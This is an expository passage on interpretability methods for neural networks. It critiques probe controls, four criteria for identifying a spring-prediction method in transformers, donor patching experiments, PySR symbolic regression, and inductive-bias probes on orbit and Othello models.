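What the test measures depends on which parts of the network are randomized. Randomizing only the layers above the trained word vectors isolates what those layers add, while randomizing the whole network also removes what the word vectors learned. In a target search, each random network needs its own full search, for the reason given in the previous section. This baseline matters even more for methods that learn a transformation of the activations.

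### Controls built for one particular doubt

More recent work adapts the random labels to the shortcut that seems most likely. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had a language model reason step by step about a question and saved its activations at every token. They then asked the same question without allowing any reasoning, and pasted in the activations from one of those tokens. If the model answered correctly, they labelled those activations "recovering", and otherwise "failed". They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activations.

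Tokens early in the reasoning were more likely to be recovering, so a probe could do well by detecting a token's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained probes on two kinds of control labels. One gave all tokens at the same position a single random label, which a probe can predict only by identifying the position. The other shuffled the real labels among tokens at the same position, which kept each position's true success rate but broke the link between labels and particular questions.

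| Average AUC over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The middle row shows that the activations contain some information about position. But a probe that could use only each position's success rate would score barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so position explains little of the real result. The probe for Qwen failed on questions about causal judgement, which the averages don't show. Its AUC there was only 0.524, slightly below its score when each position was assigned one random label.

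The control probes used the regularization strength that worked best for the real labels, rather than one tuned for the control labels. This gives the real probe a small advantage, though probably not enough to explain gaps of 0.2 or more.

A researcher probing for an agent's heading could use the same design. If the agent usually faces north in one corridor and east in another, a probe can predict its heading fairly well from its position. Shuffling the headings among steps on the same square preserves the relationship between position and heading but removes any other relationship between the activations and heading. If the probe predicts the real headings no better than the shuffled ones, it may be using position alone. If the agent always faces the same way on a given square, the shuffle changes nothing and selectivity is zero. The researcher then needs new episodes in which the agent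 crosses the same squares in different directions.

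## The harmonic oscillator: a short list of candidate variables put to four tests

Tests with random labels and untrained networks show how much of a probe's score doesn't depend on what the network learned, but they don't help to choose between several sensible targets. In *How Do Transformers Model Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) had a very short list of targets to choose between. They trained small transformers to predict the motion of a mass on a spring, wrote down three textbook methods for doing this, and looked in the activations for the quantity that each method has to work out along the way. They call such a quantity an intermediate, because it is neither an input nor an output.

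They trained 25 transformers per task, one for each combination of one to five layers with 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 activations per position. They developed their tests on an easier problem before applying them to the spring.

### A probe that also fits the target

In the easier problem, each series has its own slope w between −0.75 and 0.75. The network receives pairs of numbers x and y with y = wx, then a new x, and has to predict the new y. The obvious intermediate is w, but the network doesn't need to compute it. Given x₁, y₁ and x₂, it could calculate w = y₁/x₁ and multiply by x₂, or it could calculate x₂/x₁ and multiply by y₁, which gives the same answer.

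A network that does use w might store some function of it, such as its square. To allow for this, Kantamneni and colleagues use what they call a Taylor probe, which Liu devised. For an intermediate I and activations h, it looks for numbers a₁ to aₙ and weights b such that

a₁I + a₂I² + … + aₙIⁿ ≈ b·h + constant

An ordinary linear probe fits only the right-hand side. The Taylor probe fits both sides at once by canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of each of two sets of variables such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. Here the two sets are the powers of I and the activations. The score is the R² between the two sums, and n was at most 5.

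Polynomials can approximate any continuous function over a limited range, so a single fit searches a large family of parameterizations. But the score is for the best-fitting polynomial, which may leave out something important. Suppose the activations encode the size of w but not its sign, so a slope of 0.5 can't be told apart from one of −0.5. A linear probe for w scores 0, but a Taylor probe of degree 2 selects w² and scores about 0.94 despite the missing sign.

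Kantamneni and colleagues examined the encodings of w on the networks' own training data, and they describe no held-out split for the probes in either experiment. Sampling noise is still a minor worry. If they fitted each probe to all 5,000 series, a probe between five powers of w and 32 activations of pure noise would reach an R² of only about 0.01. Five coefficients are also far too few to match an arbitrary function of 5,000 different slopes. The missing split matters more because nobody tested whether the encodings hold for slopes outside the training range, where the networks' predictions did hold.

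The larger networks mostly encoded w linearly, and many of the smaller ones didn't encode it. Three networks showed signs of a quadratic encoding. Powers of w above the second added almost nothing.

### From an encoding to a method

Kantamneni and colleagues turned this exercise into four criteria for deciding whether a network uses a method:

1. The activations encode the method's intermediate.
2. Networks that encode the intermediate better also predict better.
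3. Somewhere in the network, the intermediate explains almost all the variance of the activations.
4. Changing the intermediate inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

They treat the first two as correlational evidence, the third as weak causal evidence and the fourth as strong causal evidence.

The third criterion needs a probe that runs backwards. A reverse probe predicts the activations from the intermediate, like the encoding models of brain research. For the slope, it is

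h ≈ w·p + w²·q + r

where p, q and r are lists of fitted numbers, each as long as h. The two directions can give very different scores. If w occupies one faint direction among large unrelated signals, an ordinary probe can recover it perfectly, while a reverse probe explains almost none of the variance. A high reverse score shows that the variable dominates that place in the network. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that a network would hardly devote so much room to a variable it didn't use.

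This argument is weaker than the label "causal" suggests, because nobody has intervened on the network yet. An earlier student paper on the same regression problem, Kantamneni, Kim and colleagues' *How Do Transformers "Do" Math?*, contains a counterexample. The slope explained the same share of the variance in two of its networks, but interventions worked much better in one than in the other.

For the fourth criterion, they used the reverse probe to calculate the activations for a slope of 0.5, put those activations into the network for every series, and divided the output by x to see which slope the network had applied. This worked fully in 4 of the 25 networks, worked partly in 5, and failed in 16. In networks with a quadratic encoding, the resulting slopes included both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected if the network stored the square of the slope. The results show that a criterion based on intervention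 is much harder to meet than one based on decoding, but the failures don't prove that those networks ignore w.

### Three ways to predict a spring

The mass has a position x and a velocity v, and its motion follows the equation

ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0

where each dot stands for a rate of change. The natural frequency ω₀ sets how fast the mass oscillates, and the damping γ sets how quickly friction brings it to rest. If s is the pair (x, v), the same law says that s changes at the rate As, where A is a table with the rows (0, 1) and (−ω₀², −2γ). The network sees s at regular intervals of length Δt and predicts the next one.

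| Method | Prediction of the next state | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | Σ αⱼsₙ₋ⱼ + Σ βⱼ(AΔt)sₙ₋ⱼ | AΔt |
| Taylor expansion | sₙ + (AΔt)sₙ + (AΔt)²sₙ/2 + (AΔt)³sₙ/6 + … | (AΔt)ʲ |
| Matrix exponential | e^(AΔt)sₙ | e^(AΔt) |

The multistep method combines several states and their rates of change, using fixed coefficients α and β. The Taylor expansion starts from the latest state only and adds ever smaller corrections. The matrix exponential is what the expansion becomes if it never stops, and it is exact. Without damping, its rows are

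(cos ω₀Δt, sin ω₀Δt / ω₀) and (−ω₀ sin ω₀Δt, cos ω₀Δt)

The other two methods are approximations that are accurate only for short time steps. For a mass released from rest at x = 1, a Taylor expansion up to the third power gives a position of 0.883 after one thirteenth of a period, close to the true position of 0.885. After half a period, the expansion gives −3.93, but the true position is −1.

Kantamneni and colleagues generated 5,000 undamped series of 65 steps. Each series had its own frequency and its own interval of up to a full period, so the network had to infer both from the earlier states. For the Taylor expansion they probed (AΔt)³, because the first power is already the multistep intermediate. They used only linear probes this time, because most networks had encoded w linearly.

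All three intermediates depend on the same two numbers, ω₀ and Δt, and anyone who knows AΔt can calculate e^(AΔt). The comparison is therefore between parameterizations of the same information, as with colour and ownership in Othello.

### The exponential comes first on every test

The first and third rows of results give the highest R² found, the second gives a correlation across networks, and the last gives the share of the 25 networks in which the intervention beat guessing.

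| Criterion | Motion | AΔt | (AΔt)³ | e^(AΔt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Encoding of the intermediate | Undamped | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| | Damped | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 2. Correlation of encoding with performance | Undamped | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| | Damped | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 3. Variance of the activations explained | Undamped | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| | Damped | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 4. Successful interventions | Undamped | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
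| | Damped | – | – | – |

For undamped motion, the matrix exponential scores best in every row. The second row is the least informative, because larger networks may both predict better and encode everything better. It still gives some evidence that the matrix exponential is not something almost any network would encode, since the networks that predicted badly also had weaker encodings. Probe scores for untrained networks would have tested this directly, but Kantamneni and colleagues report none.

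For the last row, the intervention replaced a network's activations with those that the reverse probe calculated from the intermediate. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted the spring's motion better than guessing, compared with 11 for each rival. Beating a guess is easier than making a network apply a chosen slope, so the 18 successes don't mean that interventions worked better here than in the regression problem. The size of the errors is stronger evidence for the matrix exponential, since they were about ten times smaller with it than with the rivals.

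In a second intervention, they changed Δt, recalculated the intermediate and the activations, and checked whether the network now predicted the spring's motion for the new interval. They tried this on two networks, one chosen because its reverse probes had worked best for the other candidates. The exponential gave the best results in both, and changing ω₀ instead of Δt led to the same conclusion.

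The rival candidates failed because the reverse probe is linear and couldn't rebuild the activations from them accurately, even though AΔt completely determines the exponential. This makes the test well suited to comparing parameterizations, but it also makes the third and fourth criteria overlap, because the better an intermediate reproduces the activations, the less the replacement disturbs the network. A contrived target, defined as the network's own average activations for each ω₀ and Δt, would reproduce them best and could pass both interventions. It is excluded only because the candidates come from a short list of textbook methods.

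### Activations made from the winner alone

If the multistep method had been the only candidate, its results might have looked like a discovery. A linear probe recovered AΔt with an R² of up to 0.66, networks that performed better encoded it better, and 11 interventions did better than guessing.

Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the rival methods scored well only because they resemble the exponential. To check, they generated synthetic activations from e^(AΔt) alone and measured the rival methods on the first and third criteria. The scores were close to those from the real networks. AΔt and (AΔt)³ would therefore be about as decodable in a network that used only the exponential, so their decodability is not evidence that the network uses them. The rival methods probably scored well on the synthetic activations because the exponential can be written as a series in their intermediates,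 as the table of methods shows.

Researchers can reuse this check in almost any target search. They assume that the winning candidate is the true variable, simulate activations from it, and score every other candidate on the simulated activations.

The opposite simulation is just as important, because a network that encoded only AΔt might make the exponential look good. We can calculate this by hand for ideal activations. Two of the four entries of e^(AΔt) are cos ω₀Δt. In the training data, ω₀Δt is uniformly distributed over a full cycle, in which the cosine falls and rises symmetrically, so it is uncorrelated with either varying entry of AΔt. A linear probe would have an R² of 0 for those two entries and slightly more than 0.5 for the others, or about 0.26 on average. If the activations contained only (AΔt)³, the average would be about 0.28. Both averages are far below the exponential's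 score of 0.84, so the resemblance between the candidates can't explain that score.

None of this excludes a network that uses the exponential together with something else, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge.

### Adding friction

Kantamneni and colleagues then trained new networks on damped springs, whose swings shrink over time. The exponential lost almost all of its lead, as its best encoding fell from 0.84 to 0.54, barely above the 0.51 for AΔt. The share of variance it explained fell from 78 to 16 per cent, and even all the candidates together explained less than a quarter. The table has no intervention results for damped springs, and they say this case makes them cautious about how far their finding generalizes.

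They suggest three explanations. The network may use a method that isn't on the list. A rougher method may be enough, because a damped spring always settles towards zero, and the encodings did fade as the series went on. Or the intermediates may be harder to store, because damping raises the number of distinct varying entries from three to four for the exponential and from two to three for AΔt.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it changed more than the damping. To keep the motion from dying out too soon, Kantamneni and colleagues cut the series from 65 to 32 steps and limited Δt to one thirteenth of the undamped period. At such short intervals the approximate methods are nearly as accurate as the exact one, so the exponential has less of an advantage and the candidates are harder to tell apart. Testing undamped springs with equally short steps would show how much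 of the drop is due to friction. The damped result doesn't support the broader claim that transformers predict springs with the matrix exponential, though it doesn't refute the result for undamped springs either.

A network's success on a new kind of motion is weak evidence about which method it uses. Networks trained only on springs that oscillate while they settle could also predict springs with so much friction that they never oscillate. Physicists write different formulas for the two cases, and Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the network must use a numerical method that covers both, but many methods do. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) reports that small transformers can also forecast systems they never trained on, with better results than simple baselines.

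### Methods missing from the list

At least one exact method for undamped springs isn't among the three:

sₙ₊₁ = 2 cos(ω₀Δt)·sₙ − sₙ₋₁

The shortcut works for steps of any length and requires only the number 2 cos ω₀Δt, which is twice an entry of the matrix exponential. In a network that used this shortcut, a probe for the matrix exponential would therefore succeed on half of the matrix's entries. Scoring the cosine and sine entries separately would help to distinguish the two methods, because the shortcut does not use the sines. With damping, a similar formula holds, with an extra factor on each term.

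A transformer may not learn this shortcut easily. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) studied a single layer with a single attention head. A head takes a weighted average of earlier positions in the sequence, and none of the weights can be negative. On its own, it can't add one earlier state and subtract another, as the shortcut requires, so it smooths the motion too much. The networks in the spring experiments also had one head per layer, but most had several layers, and they had other components that could get around this limit.

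Kantamneni and colleagues also left out the formula a physicist would use, which gives the position at any time from the starting position, because they thought a transformer was unlikely to learn it. *In-Context Estimation and Prediction for Parametric ODEs* (2026) describes a construction that does something similar, first recovering the parameters of the motion and then evaluating the solution, but leaves open how this relates to what trained transformers do. For an undamped spring, the difference between the physicist's formula and the matrix exponential is partly one of wording, because the formula becomes the matrix exponential when it is applied for a single step from the latest state instead of the first. The probe results support e^(AΔt) over two approximations, but they can't show whether the network computes it by "numerical" or "analytical" means.

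### Steps that are decodable but not passed on

A short list taken from a known formula is no guarantee that any of its variables matter to the network. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find a digit of a number in another base. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means taking the remainder after division by B. For example, 255 in base 16 has the digit 15 in position 0 and again in position 1. The formula suggests a calculation in four steps, each with a result that a probe can look for.

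Three ten-layer networks learned the task from numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. They answered correctly on 99.83 per cent of the number and base combinations held out from training. Darade and Thorat then trained linear probes at every layer and token position, using only held-out combinations. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the examples into five parts and scores the probe on each part after fitting it on the other four.

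| Target | Best place to decode it | R² from activations | R² from N, B and D directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | Token for D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D | Token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| N / B^D, rounded down | Token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Remainder (the answer) | Output, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The scores are higher than any in the spring experiments, and the steps appear in roughly the order of the formula. These results are consistent with the network calculating the quotient at the token for D and sending it to the output, but they don't establish that it does.

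A comparison with untrained networks gives some reason for doubt, because the intermediate steps were substantially decodable before training, in some cases almost as well as afterwards. Training improved decoding, but for the quotients at the token for D it closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's R² and a perfect score. The probes may also have memorized some values. The held-out examples contain only ten bases and at most 58 combinations of B and D, while each token has 384 activations, and the cross-validation put examples with the same combination in both the training and test sets.

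Darade and Thorat tested the route from the token for D to the output by blocking attention along it. Accuracy was still 99.75 per cent with layers 4 to 9 blocked, and 91.04 per cent with layers 2 to 9 blocked. Blocking layer 1 as well reduced it to 35.06 per cent, close to the 32.06 per cent with the whole route blocked. In layer 1, the output reads what the token for D held after layer 0, before the quotients are most decodable. This timing is suggestive but not conclusive, because the quotients are already quite decodable early.

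The decisive experiment tested what information the route carries. Darade and Thorat ran the network on one problem but let the output read the token for D from a second problem, the donor, at every layer, leaving everything else unchanged. Each donor differed from the original in only one of N, B and D, and had a different answer. If the output reads a quotient from this token, replacing that quotient with one for another number or base should change the answer.

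| What differs in the donor | Network gives the original answer | Network gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

Only D made a difference. A probe can read quotients almost perfectly from the token for D, but the output uses that token only to determine which digit to report. Swapping layer 1 alone, with donors that differed in D, produced the donor's answer in 67.63 per cent of cases. This shows that the early part of the route has a large influence during normal operation, though the figure ranged from 43 to 81 per cent across the three networks.

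N and B could still be combined elsewhere before the output, so Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention routes that could do the task on its own. The networks stayed 93.40 per cent accurate with 28.33 per cent of the possible connections between tokens. In this reduced network, N, B and D reached the output along mostly separate paths, and all three networks shared 17 of the 18 connections found. These paths are sufficient for the task, but there may be others.

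Darade and Thorat's result rules out the account that the probes suggested, in which the network does the division at an earlier token and passes on the result. They don't claim that the network never follows the formula. They didn't analyse the calculation at the output, where N, B and D come together, and the network may well work out a quotient there. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found a similar split in networks trained on balanced brackets. Variables describing the nesting were decodable, but behaviour depended more on whether each closing bracket attended to the most recent bracket still open.

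The donor experiment has an advantage over the interventions on the spring because it uses activations the network produced itself instead of building them with a reverse probe. A poor linear fit therefore can't make a candidate fail. The experiment also tests whether the variable changes with N, as a quotient would but a digit position wouldn't.

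## Planetary orbits: symbolic regression as a search for the law

Kantamneni and colleagues wrote down their three candidates for the spring by hand, and the list left out at least one exact method. In symbolic regression, a computer generates the candidates, so nobody has to think of the right variable beforehand. It searches for a formula that predicts a quantity from a few given variables and returns that formula, such as m₁m₂/r², whereas an ordinary regression returns a set of weights. But the search is much larger, which makes a good fit weaker evidence.

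### How many formulas there are

Suppose the variables are two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them, and that a formula may add, subtract, multiply and divide. A formula with n operators has room for n + 1 variables. With four choices for each operator and three for each variable, the number of written expressions is

Cₙ × 4ⁿ × 3ⁿ⁺¹

where Cₙ is the number of ways to place the brackets.

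| Operators | Ways to place brackets | Written expressions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36 |
| 2 | 2 | 864 |
| 3 | 5 | 25,920 |
| 4 | 14 | 870,912 |
| 5 | 42 | 31,352,832 |

Many of these expressions are the same function written differently. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r². Of the 25,920 expressions with three operators, 30 equal m₁m₂/r², including (m₁·m₂)/(r·r) and (m₁/r)·(m₂/r).

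Even with 31 million candidate formulas, the worst-case limit on overstated accuracy is still only about 10 percentage points for yes/no targets and 1,000 independent cases. Adjustable constants are a bigger problem. Most scientific formulas contain some, which makes the list of candidates infinite, and a long formula with several constants can fit a lot of noise.

### How PySR searches

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a free program for symbolic regression. PySR stores each formula as a tree in which every operator, variable and constant is a node. By default, a formula's complexity is its number of nodes, so (m₁·m₂)/(r·r) has a complexity of 7.

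PySR starts with short random formulas, by default in 40 populations of 1,000, and improves each population by a process modelled on evolution:

1. Draw 12 formulas at random and rank them by how well they fit, with a penalty for complexities that have recently been common.
2. Pick the best with a probability of 90 per cent. Otherwise move on to the next best, with the same probability, and so on.
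3. Copy the winner and change the copy at random, for example by replacing a plus with a times, altering a constant or cutting off a branch. One time in a hundred, swap branches between two winners instead.
4. Put the new formula in the place of the oldest one. PySR rejects some changes that make the fit worse, and becomes stricter about this as the round goes on.
5. After many such changes, simplify every formula algebraically and tune its constants.

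PySR simplifies formulas only occasionally because some good formulas can be reached only through a redundant one. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but changing one x to y gives x·x − x·y. PySR removes the oldest formula rather than the worst so that one early success doesn't take over the population. PySR's introductory example runs for 40 iterations, which involve hundreds of thousands of changes to formulas.

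The result is a list of the most accurate formula at each complexity, known as a trade-off curve. To choose from it, PySR can give each formula a score, the drop in the logarithm of the loss (the prediction error) per added node:

score = −Δ ln(loss) / Δ complexity

The losses in this example are invented.

| Complexity | Best formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m₂ | 0.80 | – |
| 3 | m₁·m₂ | 0.50 | 0.24 |
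| 5 | (m₁·m₂)/r | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 7 | (m₁·m₂)/(r·r) | 0.010 | 1.50 |
| 9 | (m₁·m₂)/(r·r + 0.02) | 0.009 | 0.05 |

The formula with nine nodes has the lowest loss, but the one with seven has by far the highest score. A user can tell PySR to pick the lowest loss or the highest score. The default, according to PySR's *Features and Options*, combines accuracy and complexity. The score measures how suddenly the fit improves, not how good it is, so one formula will have the highest score even if every formula on the curve is poor.

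Cranmer tested PySR on nine laws that scientists originally found from data, such as Kepler's third law. PySR recovered seven of them in all five attempts, but never Planck's radiation law or the Rydberg formula. Cranmer counted a law as recovered if it appeared anywhere on the trade-off curve, which he checked by eye to avoid depending on what he calls the "somewhat arbitrary" rules for choosing one formula. That is a fair test of the search, but a researcher who doesn't already know the law still has to choose a formula from the curve.

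### Forces inside a graph network

The best-known use of symbolic regression on the inside of a neural network predates PySR's paper. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues simulated particles that attract or repel each other, and trained graph networks to predict each particle's acceleration. A graph network computes a list of numbers, called a message, for every pair of particles. It adds up the messages that each particle receives, and a second function turns the sum into the prediction. Physicists likewise calculate the net force on a particle by adding up the forces from all the others.

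This structure alone didn't make the messages look like forces, so Cranmer and colleagues also had to keep the messages small. One version limited each message to as many numbers as there were dimensions of space (a bottleneck), while another allowed 100 numbers but penalized the network for using them. They then took the message components that varied most and measured how well a weighted sum of the true force components predicted each one. The table shows the R² in two dimensions.

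| Force | 100 numbers, no penalty | Bottleneck | 100 numbers, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Attraction falling as 1/r | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gravity (1/r²) | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

The three versions predicted about equally well, with test errors of 0.047, 0.046 and 0.045 for springs. How well a version predicted therefore didn't determine whether its messages resembled forces.

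A short argument explains why size matters. Suppose a network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours, and let φ be the function that turns summed messages into a prediction. For a given receiving particle,

φ(e₁ + e₂ + …) = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂) + …

where e₁, e₂ and so on are the messages. So φ must be linear in the messages. If a message has as many numbers as the force, φ is normally invertible, and each message is a linear transformation of the force. If it has 100 numbers, φ isn't invertible, and the messages can also contain material that φ ignores.

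Cranmer and colleagues predicted messages from forces, as a reverse probe does, so despite the scores near zero, an ordinary probe might have found the force by reading all 100 numbers together. The restriction removes the other signals and leaves one quantity for symbolic regression to describe.

They gave the strongest message component to Eureqa, an older program, along with the particles' masses, charges and positions. For springs in two dimensions, it returned

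0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the particles. This is almost exactly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), the spring force measured along one slanted direction. For gravity, the formula left out the receiving particle's own mass, which makes sense because that mass cancels out of its acceleration.

A formula for one component of the activations just writes out the contrived target T = w·g(z), and every network has such formulas. The spring formula is informative because it is short and matches the simulation's law, which Eureqa was not given. Eureqa's inputs did include r and Δx already computed, which gave it some help. Cranmer and colleagues also report that the method doesn't always recover the law, especially when the messages aren't compact.

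Splitting the network into parts also makes the search smaller. If two nested functions each have a billion candidate formulas, a search for both at once must consider 10¹⁸ combinations. Recording the output of each trained part allows a researcher to search for the two formulas separately.

Cranmer and colleagues also tested the method on a problem where nobody knew the right formula in advance. They trained a graph network on simulated clumps of dark matter to predict how much denser than average each clump's surroundings are. They held out the densest 20 per cent of clumps, trained the network on the rest and extracted a formula from it, which had the same form as one they had found using all the data. The formula did much better than the network on the held-out clumps. Its average error rose only from 0.081 on the training clumps to 0.089 on the held-out ones, while the network's rose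 from 0.063 to 0.142. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), an earlier version of the project, used a similar check on the network itself, which could predict systems with more bodies than it had trained on.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer would learn Newton's law without the graph network's built-in sum over pairs. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. It received the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones.

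The transformer's predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. But planets move so little between observations that repeating the last position would already give an R² of about 0.998, relative to always guessing the average position on the orbit. The transformer's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, so it had learned a great deal about orbits.

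Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, training it further to output the strength of the force between a planet and its sun. The training data were 9,000 systems with one planet each, plus two observations from each of 1,000 test systems. The masses in a system never change, so given those two observations, the model only had to learn the effect of distance. The researchers tested it on the 5,000 moments most similar to ones in the training data.

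They ran PySR on the fine-tuned transformer's outputs, with the true masses and distance as variables. PySR could use addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentials and inverses, in formulas of up to 20 nodes. Newton's law needs only ten nodes, including its constant. They did this for five samples of 1,000 points, and for each sample kept the highest-scoring formula from three runs.

| Sample | Formula for the transformer's predicted force |
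|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

For comparison, they built an "oracle" with access to the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted each force from the two training examples with the most similar states. PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. The data, operators and scoring rule were therefore good enough to find the law when the predictions followed it.

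Vafa and colleagues used one fine-tuned network and drew the samples at random from one test set, so the same function produced every prediction. The experiment therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Five different formulas more likely mean that none of them describes that function well, and that the highest-scoring one varied by chance.

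The formulas themselves support the same conclusion. The formula for sample 2 depends only on m₁ and the one for sample 5 only on m₂. One of these is the planet's mass, which in the simulations is at most a thousandth of the sun's. If PySR received masses in the simulation's units, the formula that uses only the planet's mass changes by less than 0.1% across all the planets, so it is practically constant, although the true force varies enormously.

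The results do show that the transformer failed to use Newton's law to generalize from several thousand systems. Other versions of the test had similar outcomes. When Vafa and colleagues gave the transformer 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. For a transformer trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, PySR found the formula m₁/exp(r). The researchers also gave the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro an orbit with 10 of its 450 force values filled in, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor.

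None of these experiments tested whether a probe can read the force from the original network's activations. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and PySR used only the outputs. The original network could have encoded the force in a form that fine-tuning didn't use. If fine-tuning had succeeded, the network might have learned about forces only during fine-tuning.

### Testing how a network extends new tasks

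Vafa and colleagues' main method is an "inductive bias probe". It tests how a network generalizes after fine-tuning on a small new task, whereas the probes so far were small models trained on activations. If the network represents the world in terms of certain states, it should treat two inputs alike when they lead to the same state.

When the number of states is finite, the procedure is simple. Assign a random output, 0 or 1, to every state. Fine-tune the network on 100 examples and record its predictions for other inputs. Repeat this with 100 different assignments, starting again from the original network each time. Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to, and ŷ(x) the fine-tuned network's prediction. The two measures are

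R-IB = P( ŷ(x) = ŷ(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( ŷ(x) = ŷ(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

where P is the share of pairs and assignments for which the statement holds. R-IB measures whether the network respects states, by giving the same answer for the same state. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes them. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0, and random guessing does the reverse, so a good result needs both.

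Both formulas use φ only to check whether two states are equal. If we relabel the states one-to-one, the same pairs remain equal and neither measure changes. In Othello, switching from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" is such a relabelling unless someone has passed, so it doesn't affect either measure, even though linear probes succeeded with only one of the two labellings.

This removes the need to search for a parameterization and the risk of overfitting one. But the method also can't identify which parameterization the network uses, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation for anyone looking for the exact representation.

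They tested five kinds of network on Othello. The "untrained" networks learned the same small tasks from random weights, without first learning to predict moves.

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on Othello | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
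| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training on Othello raised R-IB in four of the five models but lowered D-IB in all of them. The transformer did not improve on either measure, although its top prediction was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time. Without the untrained baseline, readers might have taken an R-IB of 0.703 as evidence that a model partly represents the board.

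The test games may explain part of that high baseline. Vafa and colleagues used 210 ten-move openings that contain the same moves in different orders, and cut them off at every length. Two of these partial games can reach the same board only if they fill the same squares, so a network whose output depends only on which squares are filled would have a perfect R-IB.

Low D-IB is also ambiguous. Two boards that differ by one disc count as different states and have independent random outputs. But a network that encodes every square accurately would have similar activations for both, and after a little fine-tuning it would tend to give them the same answer.

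On more ordinary tasks, though, the trained transformer did better than the untrained one. When the new task was to identify whether black or white had more discs, the trained transformer was 95.6 per cent accurate and the untrained one 75.4 per cent. It was also better at identifying which half of the board held more black discs, and whether black held more of the edge. Learning to predict moves evidently gave it something useful about the board, even though the test with random labels for whole boards didn't show this.

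Vafa and colleagues also tested a rival definition of the state, in which two boards count as the same if they allow the same legal moves. If the networks represent only the legal moves, they should confuse such boards more often than other pairs, and in all five cases they did. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.458 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. But boards that allow the same moves probably also have more discs in common, which could account for some of the difference. Comparing pairs with the same number of differing squares would separate the two explanations.

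Orbital states are continuous, so checking whether two states are exactly equal is no longer useful. Vafa and colleagues instead fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small tasks whose outputs were linear functions of the state (masses, relative positions and velocities). They then checked whether its predictions were similar for the same pairs of inputs as an oracle's, and often they weren't. This version of the test does depend on how the state is parameterized, because a linear function of horizontal and vertical position isn't linear in distance and direction. A transformer that represented orbits by their shape could do badly on the test even if it encoded where the planets are going.

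### Kepler's variables or Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for that kind of alternative. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler had described each planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. A network could predict a planet's next position in at least two ways. It could fit an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continue along it, or it could compute the force from the last few positions and calculate how that force changes the planet's motion.

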